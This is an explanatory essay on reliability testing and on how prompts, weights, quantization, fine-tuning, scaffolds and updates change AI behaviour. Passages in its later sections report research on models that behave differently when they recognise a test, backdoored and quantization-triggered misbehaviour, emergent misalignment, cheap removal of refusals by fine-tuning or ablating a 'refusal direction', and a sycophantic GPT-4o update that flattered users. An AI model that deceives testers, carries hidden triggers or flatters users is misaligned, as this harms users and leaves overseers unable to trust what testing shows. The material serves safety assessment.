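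This problem arose with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Littlewood reports that the original requirement was a failure probability of 10^-4. The tests were intensive but did not represent real demands on the system, so they could not support a direct statistical claim. Experts weighed them with the other evidence and settled on 10^-3, which proved sufficient when the safety of the whole plant was reassessed.

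An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures rather than drawing them from the operational profile. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one in ten million ordinary prompts. It would probably pass three million random tests, and the resulting claim of at most one failure in a million would be true. But an attacker who found one of the bad prompts could use it repeatedly and share it. Test results also don't represent real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

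The test oracle, which judges whether the system passed each test, also has to be right. If it detects only half of the failures, a clean record supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it misses a whole class of failures, more tests will not reveal them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned move. When the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so engineers have to reconstruct that from a simulation. The paper also shows that if a log counts the monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

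Independence between tests is the hardest assumption to check. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row in sudden fog, and a test program may happen to produce a long series of easy cases. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with the probability that a test fails and the probability that a failure follows another failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is 1, every test in a run has the same result as the first test, so a system with a failure probability just above 10^-4 has about a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

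If an assessor allows even a small chance of such correlation, confidence rises with the first clean tests, peaks and then falls towards zero. The longer the clean run, the more it suggests correlation, because any independent system that can fail at all becomes less and less likely to produce it, while a perfectly correlated system remains just as likely to do so.

A doubt of well under 1% about whether tests were independent can change what they show. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests were independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10^-5. If the assessor has a 0.35% suspicion that they were positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to 0.1. The jump looks so large partly because the suspicion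 keeps confidence just under 99% for every tight bound. With the same suspicion, an assessor who accepts 98% confidence could still claim a failure probability below 10^-4.

The same model has two exceptions to the eventual fall in confidence. If the system might have no faults, that possibility explains a long clean run as well as correlation does, so confidence levels off. An occasional failure can also prevent the fall, since a mixture of successes and failures rules out perfect correlation. These are worst-case results, and they don't show that correlation is common. But they mean that an assessor who suspects the test setup has to investigate it, because more clean results from the same setup cannot resolve the doubt.

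### What self-driving cars have shown

Road testing meets these conditions better than most AI evaluations do, because the cars face real traffic and serious crashes are hard to miss. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving it would take to show that the cars were safe. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The 3/n rule gives the distance that self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe:

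3 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the rate for human drivers, proving that they were safer would take about five billion miles of driving, during which about 43 people would die.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the first calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. If there is a single death, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million in the ordinary calculation, and from 69 million to about 1.6 billion for the confident assessor. The second increase is larger because the least favourable prior in this case puts the assessor's 90% on a car that would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against it.

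The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about as many as in RAND's first estimate. They drove those miles in five American metropolitan areas. The table compares their crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
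| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes in 271.3 million miles, we can be 95% confident that the cars' crash rate is below 0.03 per million miles, which is roughly a seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that the cars have had far fewer serious crashes than people would have had on those roads.

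The strength of the evidence varies by city. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars covered 67.1 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death. The 3/n rule puts the rate there below 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human benchmark of 0.15. Waymo's cars also had no such crashes in Atlanta, but they covered only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22, so Atlanta's serious-crash record alone cannot show that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

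Whether miles driven in one city can count in another depends on how similar the conditions are. Zhao and colleagues consider cars that have driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough for the confident assessor to accept them there. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the cars, the cars need another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, they need 170 million, more than they needed in the first city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with a similar limit. With 200 clean driving scenarios in a new setting, adding 1,000 from an old one raises confidence only from 84% to 90%, and adding more old scenarios helps little.

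Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Developers usually update the software as the miles accumulate, so a driving record covers several versions. The results therefore support claims about past driving in particular places more directly than claims about the next version or about driving on a snowy mountain road.

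Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so the same mileage supports much weaker claims about them. Even if there had been no deaths in the 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the average for human drivers in 2013. To show from mileage alone that its cars were 100 times safer than that average, Waymo would need 27.5 billion miles without a death. Its cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace the test would take more than 130 years.

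## How small changes alter what an AI system can do

The second premise claims that small changes can break an AI system's capabilities. Experiments support this for some changes and contradict it for many others. They also show fairly consistently that answers to individual questions change far more than average scores do.

Someone can change the input by rewording a prompt or laying it out differently. A developer can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, or the precision with which a computer stores them. A developer can also change the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and surrounding program through which the model acts. The premise concerns the system's design, so strictly it covers only changes to the model and the scaffold. Changes to the input still matter because they show whether the result of one test holds for similar tests.

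### Why a few load tests are enough for a bridge

Suppose a steel bridge sags by 10 millimetres under 20 tonnes and by 20 millimetres under 40. An engineer can use these two tests to predict the sag under any load in between, such as about 15 millimetres under 30 tonnes, because steel bends in proportion to the load within its normal range.

The computer scientist David Parnas argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that small changes in software need not have small effects. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of a bridge, so a small change in the load causes a small change in the sag. A digital computer has an enormous number of separate states, and neighbouring states need not behave alike. Dijkstra made the same point in *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), writing that changing a single bit, the smallest possible change, can have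 the most drastic consequences. If a computer stores the number 5 in 32 bits and the first bit flips, the number becomes 2,147,483,653.

Neural networks are less erratic than this example suggests. Apart from rounding, their internal arithmetic is continuous, so a small enough change to one weight shifts the model's scores for possible next words only slightly. But continuity doesn't limit how steeply those scores can change. The bridge engineer can interpolate because she knows the stiffness of steel, but nobody has a comparably useful figure for a large language model.

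The model also has to turn its scores into words. If it always picks the most likely word and gives "yes" a probability of 50.1% and "no" 49.9%, a shift of 0.2 percentage points can reverse the answer, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. Prompts are discrete too, so there is no prompt halfway between "Is this mushroom safe?" and "Is this mushroom unsafe?"

### Wording and format

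In the best-known early experiment on prompt format, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023) changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The accuracy of Llama-2-13B, a small open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Rewording a prompt can also have a large effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the larger Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with the worst.

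Those models date from 2023, and newer ones are steadier. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in eight standard benchmarks in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. They added typos, irrelevant context, and quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, split and merged words, and paraphrased the question. Judges checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

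The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, so a typical change of that kind lowers accuracy less.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
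| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Developers have since replaced both commercial models, and GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning. Reasoning only partly solves the problem, though. Claude Opus 4.5 got more questions right when it worked through its answers step by step, but three of the most damaging word-level changes still lowered its score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the reasoning. Changes can also compound. Some pairs cut Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on one benchmark by about 45%, and the order of the changes could affect the result.

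An average can hide most of this movement. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of Y into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose one model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 20, however they are worded. A second model answers each question correctly in 80% of its wordings. Both have an accuracy of 80% and a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For the first model, all of that variance lies between questions, so a tester who has tried one wording of a question knows whether the model will answer the others correctly. For the second, it all lies within questions, so the tester learns little from a correct answer to one wording about how the model will do on the next.

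Real models fall between the two. The variance within questions was roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the experimenters ran each prompt only once and could not separate it from ordinary randomness. Even so, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

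Some apparent losses of ability occur because a program can't read the model's answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) put questions to four models in five formats, producing 140,000 answers, and found that much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could read the answer. A model that writes "The answer is B" when the program accepts only a letter may score zero even if B is correct. A person would still understand that reply, but the same formatting error would be a real failure if the reply went to a program that controls a pump.

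Some studies found that rewording had little effect. *Brittlebench* found paraphrases fairly harmless for every model except GPT-5, although the language model that wrote them may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would attend to first when, for example, rain was falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 reworded prompts and four models, rewording caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first. The result covers only one kind of judgment and only rewrites that two judges had approved.

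Prompt writers can also reduce the sensitivity. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variants and found that the prompts that worked best also gave the most consistent results. These prompts tended to use the technical terms of the field and to state explicitly what the model should do. A tool that rewrote prompts along these lines cut the variance in performance on coding tasks by up to 40.7%. An operator who fixes the prompt template can therefore remove some of the variation before testing begins, but the operator of a public chatbot can't control what users type.

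### Weights, precision and random seeds

An experimenter has to know how much a system's answers vary when nothing changes before blaming a change for a different answer. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran the same small coding agent on 128 tasks, four times each in two separate sessions. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. Although these totals were nearly equal, results on some tasks varied from run to run. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs, solved ten every time, and had mixed results on the other 35, where it succeeded in 43% of runs. A developer who ran each task once before an update and once after it would see some results change even if the update had no effect.

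*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme result for a change to the weights. The team set one of Llama-7B's about seven billion weights to zero. The model then produced gibberish, and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did much less harm. The team found no more than six of these "super weights" in any model they examined. Each one matters because it produces a huge internal signal that the rest of the network relies on.

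Most weights are far less important. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh removed 60% of the weights from two models with about 175 billion each, with almost no loss in their ability to predict text. This depended on keeping the right weights. The number of weights changed is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the change.

Quantization is a much more common change. Developers store each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. Average accuracy often barely changes, but Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that many of a compressed model's answers can still change, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones nearly cancel out in the score. If quantization turns 40 right answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 35 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only half a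 percentage point, although 75 results have changed.

An AI system's output can change even when its weights stay the same. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The number of processors, their type and the number of prompts they handle together can all alter that order. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) set a 7-billion-weight reasoning model to always choose the most likely next token. Its accuracy still varied by up to 9% between hardware set-ups at 16-bit precision. Long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive, since a change in one early token can alter the rest of the chain. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all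 of the variation but took more memory and time.

Training depends partly on a random seed, which determines such things as the starting values of some weights and the order in which the model sees its examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a different seed for each. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested whether the copies could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. BERT is small by today's standards, so the size of the range may differ for current models. But the experiment shows that changing the seed can determine whether a model has a particular skill while barely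 changing its overall score.

Average scores can stay similar even after changes much larger than a new seed. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its 671-billion-weight model scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, and that a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. Developers can also predict some averages before they train a model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average error in predicting text by using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also warned in the report that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse as models grow.

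This evidence shows that an AI system can change without invalidating everything testers have learned about it. The evidence is most useful for claims about averages, such as the share of routine customer questions that a chatbot answers correctly. A stable average is much less useful to someone who relies on a particular answer or on the absence of a rare, serious failure.

### Fine-tuning on one task, changes in others

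Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt a model to a particular job. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none to the same questions.

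In a control experiment, the team trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in this version the user had requested the code for a computer security class. That copy did not develop the broader misbehaviour, so the code alone was not responsible. The most likely explanation is that training on unexplained sabotage strengthened a general tendency to behave like a malicious assistant, which then appeared on other subjects.

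The team also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. This version gave hostile answers to other questions mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen little wrong.

The experimenters selected the questions behind the 20% figure, and the rate was lower on a broader set, so the figure does not represent ordinary use. The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in smaller models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports, in models with as few as half a billion weights. Some of their models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. In one case, training a tiny add-on to a single layer of the network was enough to produce the effect.

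The change can also be easy to undo. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour in a model they had corrupted this way. Small amounts of training can therefore broadly worsen or improve a model's behaviour.

### Tools, instructions and retries

A scaffold can change what a system does without changing the model. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real software problems to fix. It solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for a language model, including an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors.

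Extra tools did not always help. The agent solved 15.7% of the problems with no special search tool, but only 12% with one that showed results one at a time. It tended to look through every result and use up its budget. It solved 18% when shown 100 lines of a file at a time and 12.7% when shown the whole file. GPT-4 Turbo's weights stayed the same throughout, so the comparison isolates the effect of the scaffold. It is now an old model, and newer ones may cope better with clumsy tools.

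Retries also change the score. The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* succeeded in about 20% of its runs, but solved 45 of the 128 tasks, or 35%, at least once in eight attempts. A scaffold that makes eight attempts could reach the higher figure only if it has a way to identify a correct solution. A good set of automatic tests may do this for code, but a user asking for medical advice may have no way to tell which of eight answers to believe. The score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, and a developer who reports only the model's name leaves out part of what was tested.

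### Passing hard tests and failing easy ones

Engineers often save effort by testing the worst case. A lift that can carry 1,000 kilograms can also carry 100, so nobody needs to test each lighter weight. Sifakis points out that this method works only if a system that can handle a hard situation can also handle an easier one. Sifakis counts this property as part of rationality and argues that current AI systems lack it.

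The evidence comes from driving simulations. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four open-source autopilots, including Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario, a car controlled by Apollo waits at a yield sign where its road joins a main road. A second car is approaching along the main road, and a third is ahead, beyond the junction. Joining the main road should get easier as either of the other cars gets farther away, because there is more room.

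Apollo's behaviour did not follow that order. With the approaching car 90 metres away and the car ahead between 5 and 30 metres past the junction, Apollo joined the road safely. With the car ahead 35 to 85 metres past the junction, it waited, which was also safe. But when the car ahead was 90 metres or more past the junction, leaving even more open road, Apollo pulled out just as the approaching car reached the junction and hit it in the side.

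Apollo crashed in eight of the 228 combinations of distances tested in this scenario, all within a narrow range. It always waited when the approaching car was 85 metres away, and it never crashed when the car was 95 metres away. Li and colleagues first tested distances in steps of 40 metres, and every combination was safe. They found the crashes by adding tests wherever Apollo switched from waiting to going. Worst-case testing would have missed the crashes because it would have stopped at the distances they had calculated to be the critical case, where Apollo passed.

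These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one Sifakis draws. The simulator gave the autopilots the exact positions of the other cars, so the experiments tested the software's planning but not the neural networks that recognise objects in camera images. Conventional code with a badly placed threshold could fail in the same way. The crashes show that relying on worst-case testing is unsafe for this kind of driving software, but they do not show that machine learning is the reason.

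Benchmarks of tasks that people find easy give better evidence about machine learning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems, such as counting separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. In July 2026, the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it was among the strongest models at reasoning and coding.

Newer models generally do much better on simple questions but still make occasional mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to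 Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. In every family of question variants, they gave a correct answer at least once in four attempts. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. For weaker models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently was as large as 80 percentage points.

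Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The selection of questions also matters, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore does not measure how often a model fails on ordinary simple requests, but it does show that the models usually had the ability and did not always use it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text.

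A tester therefore still has to check that a model can count mugs, even if it scores highly in advanced mathematics. One correct count also does not show that the model will count correctly after someone rearranges the mugs. Hard tests are still useful. If a model fails to break into a well-defended network under generous conditions, that is some evidence about the limits of its hacking skills. But the evidence applies to easier networks only if the tester has also tried some of them.

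### Losing a capability and losing a safeguard

The second premise is about changes that break capabilities, which are often the least dangerous kind. A chatbot that has lost its super weight writes gibberish, so the first few tests reveal the damage and nobody would rely on it. A model that loses the knowledge of how to synthesise a toxin becomes safer in that respect.

A change that removes a safeguard but leaves the capability intact is more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot can explain how to make the toxin but refuses 99.9% of requests for instructions. If an update makes it refuse only half of them, it will give out the instructions 500 times as often, though its scores in chemistry, mathematics and coding may all stay the same.

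In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also made the model less likely to refuse, though the effect was smaller. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

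Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed how cleanly refusal can come apart from ability, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, or vector. The team recorded these vectors while 13 open models read harmful and harmless requests, and used the average difference between the two groups to find a direction associated with refusing. They then removed that direction from each vector h the model computed:

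h′ = h − (h · r) r

Here r is a vector of length 1 pointing in the refusal direction, and h · r measures how far h extends along it. After this edit, the models rarely refused harmful requests, but their scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. A tester who ran only those tests would have concluded that the edit was harmless.

Losing a capability can make a system more dangerous if its safety depends on that capability. A self-driving car becomes much more dangerous if it stops recognising pedestrians. Similarly, a chatbot can refuse a disguised request for a weapon only if it can work out what the request is for.

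A new capability can also undermine a safety claim. If a developer judged a model harmless because it could not carry out a certain attack, better tools might enable it to do so, just as better commands raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 11% to 18%. The claim would then be false, even though every safeguard would still work as it did in the tests.

Someone can even design a model so that a routine change makes it misbehave. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once a user compressed them through quantization. One model wrote secure code when tested as released but often wrote insecure code after quantization. Quantization usually changes average performance very little, so users have a reason not to test the model again.

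## Whether test results still hold after the system is changed

An update does not automatically make old test results worthless. Suppose the old version of a system fails on a share p of uses, and the new version behaves differently on a share d. Wherever the new version fails, either the old version behaved the same way and so failed too, or the two versions behaved differently. The old version's failures cover a share p of all uses and the changed behaviour covers a share d, so:

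new failure probability ≤ p + d

If p is 10^-6 and d is 2%, the new version fails on at most 2.0001% of uses. The update therefore weakens the testers' guarantee from at most one failure in a million uses to at most about one in 50.

The new version would be that bad only if nearly every changed output had been right and was now wrong. Some changes repair old failures and many make no difference, so the exact figure is:

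new failure probability = p − share repaired + share broken

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, introduced the term "negative flip" for an answer that changes from right to wrong. If one in 100 changed outputs is a negative flip, the update in the example adds failures on 0.02% of uses, which is 200 times the original failure rate. To add no more than one failure per million uses, the update can have at most one negative flip per 20,000 changed outputs.

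If the requirement is looser, the old test results can still show that the system meets it after the same update. Suppose a chatbot is allowed to fail on up to 5% of uses and the old version failed on 1%. A new version that behaves differently on 2% of uses will fail on at most 3%. The second premise, that test results do not carry over, is therefore much stronger for a reactor's shutdown system than for a writing assistant.

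The bound also assumes that the operational profile stays the same. If a better version attracts users with harder questions, both p and d can change.

### Measuring the difference between versions

A tester can estimate d, the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree, by running both on a sample of real inputs and comparing their outputs. The tester doesn't need to know which outputs are correct. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) built this measure into a tool that checks each new version of a model. For example, a developer can set the tool to reject any version that changes more than 10% of the old predictions.

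The comparison also reduces the number of answers to judge. Suppose a tester runs both versions on three million inputs and they disagree on 2%, or 60,000. Only those 60,000 can contain negative flips. If the tester finds none, the added failure probability is at most 10^-6 with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. If the old version's failure probability p really is 10^-6, the new version then fails on at most two uses in a million. Showing this by testing the new version alone would require judging 1.5 million answers. At two seconds per answer, the rate Renggli and colleagues assume, the comparison saves about 800 hours of judging.

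Checking medical advice takes longer than the two seconds that may be enough to label a photograph. Free text also makes d hard to define, because two answers can give the same advice in different words. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of changing somewhere. Counting every change in wording therefore pushes d towards 100% and makes the bound useless. The tester could count only the changes that matter, but would then need an oracle again to decide which ones do.

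*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends checking the new outputs for broken constraints, such as new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data. This check is practical, but it finds only the kinds of harm that someone has listed.

Agents are even harder to compare. If the new version runs a different command early in a task, it may work with different files from then on. Many agents also behave differently each time they attempt the same task, as the small coding agent did in the experiments on fragility. The bound still holds for such systems if d measures the difference between the two versions' probabilities. If the old version approves a loan application 90% of the time and the new one 88%, d for that application is two percentage points. A tester can estimate d by asking both versions the same question many times, but an agent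 has far more possible sequences of actions than the number of times a tester could repeat a task.

### How many answers real updates break

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured negative flips between successive versions of commercial and open models. Each model read a search query and a passage, and graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The prompt stayed the same across versions, and an answer counted as correct if it matched a human's grade. The table shows results for the simpler of two prompts on two sets of queries.

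| Update | Accuracy, 2019 queries | Accuracy, 2020 queries | Negative flips, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 59.5% to 48.8% | 22.6% |
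| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |

The 28% must be a share of all answers, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the answers that GPT-4o Mini got right. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points, which would be impossible if their description were correct. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the questions that GPT-4o Mini had answered correctly.

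Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini improved accuracy when the prompt had the model grade passages against a detailed list of questions, but reduced it with another prompt. Testing the new model with one prompt was therefore a poor guide to its performance with the other.

These figures probably overstate the damage a typical user would notice. Adjacent grades can be hard to tell apart, and even the best models here often disagreed with the human graders. Some flips may also come from randomness in the commercial services. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs and found that total accuracy barely changed, but a steady total can hide changes in individual answers. But even the mildest update in the table broke one answer in 43, which is far too many for a claim of one failure in a million to carry over to the updated system.

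### Why conventional engineers can reuse more of their tests

Software engineers check an update with regression tests, rerunning existing tests on the new version to see whether anything has stopped working. They use change-impact analysis to decide which tests to rerun. They list the parts of the program that call the changed code or read data it writes, and then the parts that depend on those.

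Modular design keeps this list short. Suppose a payroll program has one module that recognises leap years and another that prints payslips. If the printing module cannot alter the leap-year module's code or data, an engineer can change the payslip's layout and know that d is zero for the leap-year function, so all the earlier tests of that function still count. However, one contributor to a safety engineers' discussion, *What do we know about software reliability?*, said that reliability testing has to start again after a change unless a sufficiently formal analysis shows that the change cannot affect reliability.

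A neural network has no such internal boundaries. Retraining can adjust billions of weights at once, and many of them contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. Engineers cannot list the questions that depend on a particular weight, so they cannot tell from the design that d is zero for medical questions after training on legal ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a guide to safety arguments for autonomous systems, accept that the full impact of changing a machine-learning component may be hard to determine. They recommend regression tests after retraining and then a gradual release.

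Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a statistical substitute for change-impact analysis. They studied six updates to open models with seven to nine billion weights. Every update raised average accuracy but also made some correct answers wrong. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. They tested whether measurements such as the new model's confidence, or the shift in its probabilities, could identify the answers that had become wrong.

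No measurement worked best for every task and update. On one multiple-choice benchmark, ranking answers by the new model's confidence rated a negative flip as riskier than an unbroken answer 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But that test covered only questions the old model had answered correctly, and users seldom know which those are. Across all the questions, the figure fell to 59% to 63%. A tester who rechecked only the answers that looked risky would therefore miss many negative flips.

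Engineers can still limit the damage a new version might do by releasing it gradually while they gather evidence. If a router outside the network sends a random 1% of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one, the service as a whole behaves differently on at most 1% of uses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues add that keeping the old version can be riskier, for instance when it has a known critical flaw.

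A company that rents a model may not know when to run its regression tests. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that providers can update a hosted model without changing its version name. They propose that customers write down what the model is allowed to do, test each category of risk separately, and block any update that fails. In their trials, the targeted tests revealed declines that overall scores did not show.

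### Updates that passed internal checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI checked an update to one of its models before release. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them identified sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. Within three days of completing the release, it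 had changed the model's instructions and begun restoring the previous version.

OpenAI first suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. If the problem appeared only when the changes were combined, testing each one separately would not have exposed it. Comparing the old and new outputs would have shown a difference, but someone would still have had to recognise the extra agreeableness as a failure.

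In August and September 2025, some users received worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* attributes this to three independent infrastructure faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality responses. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Anthropic acknowledged that it had taken too long to notice the faults. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that engineers had identified the causes by 12 September. Testing the model on a correctly configured server could not have revealed these faults.

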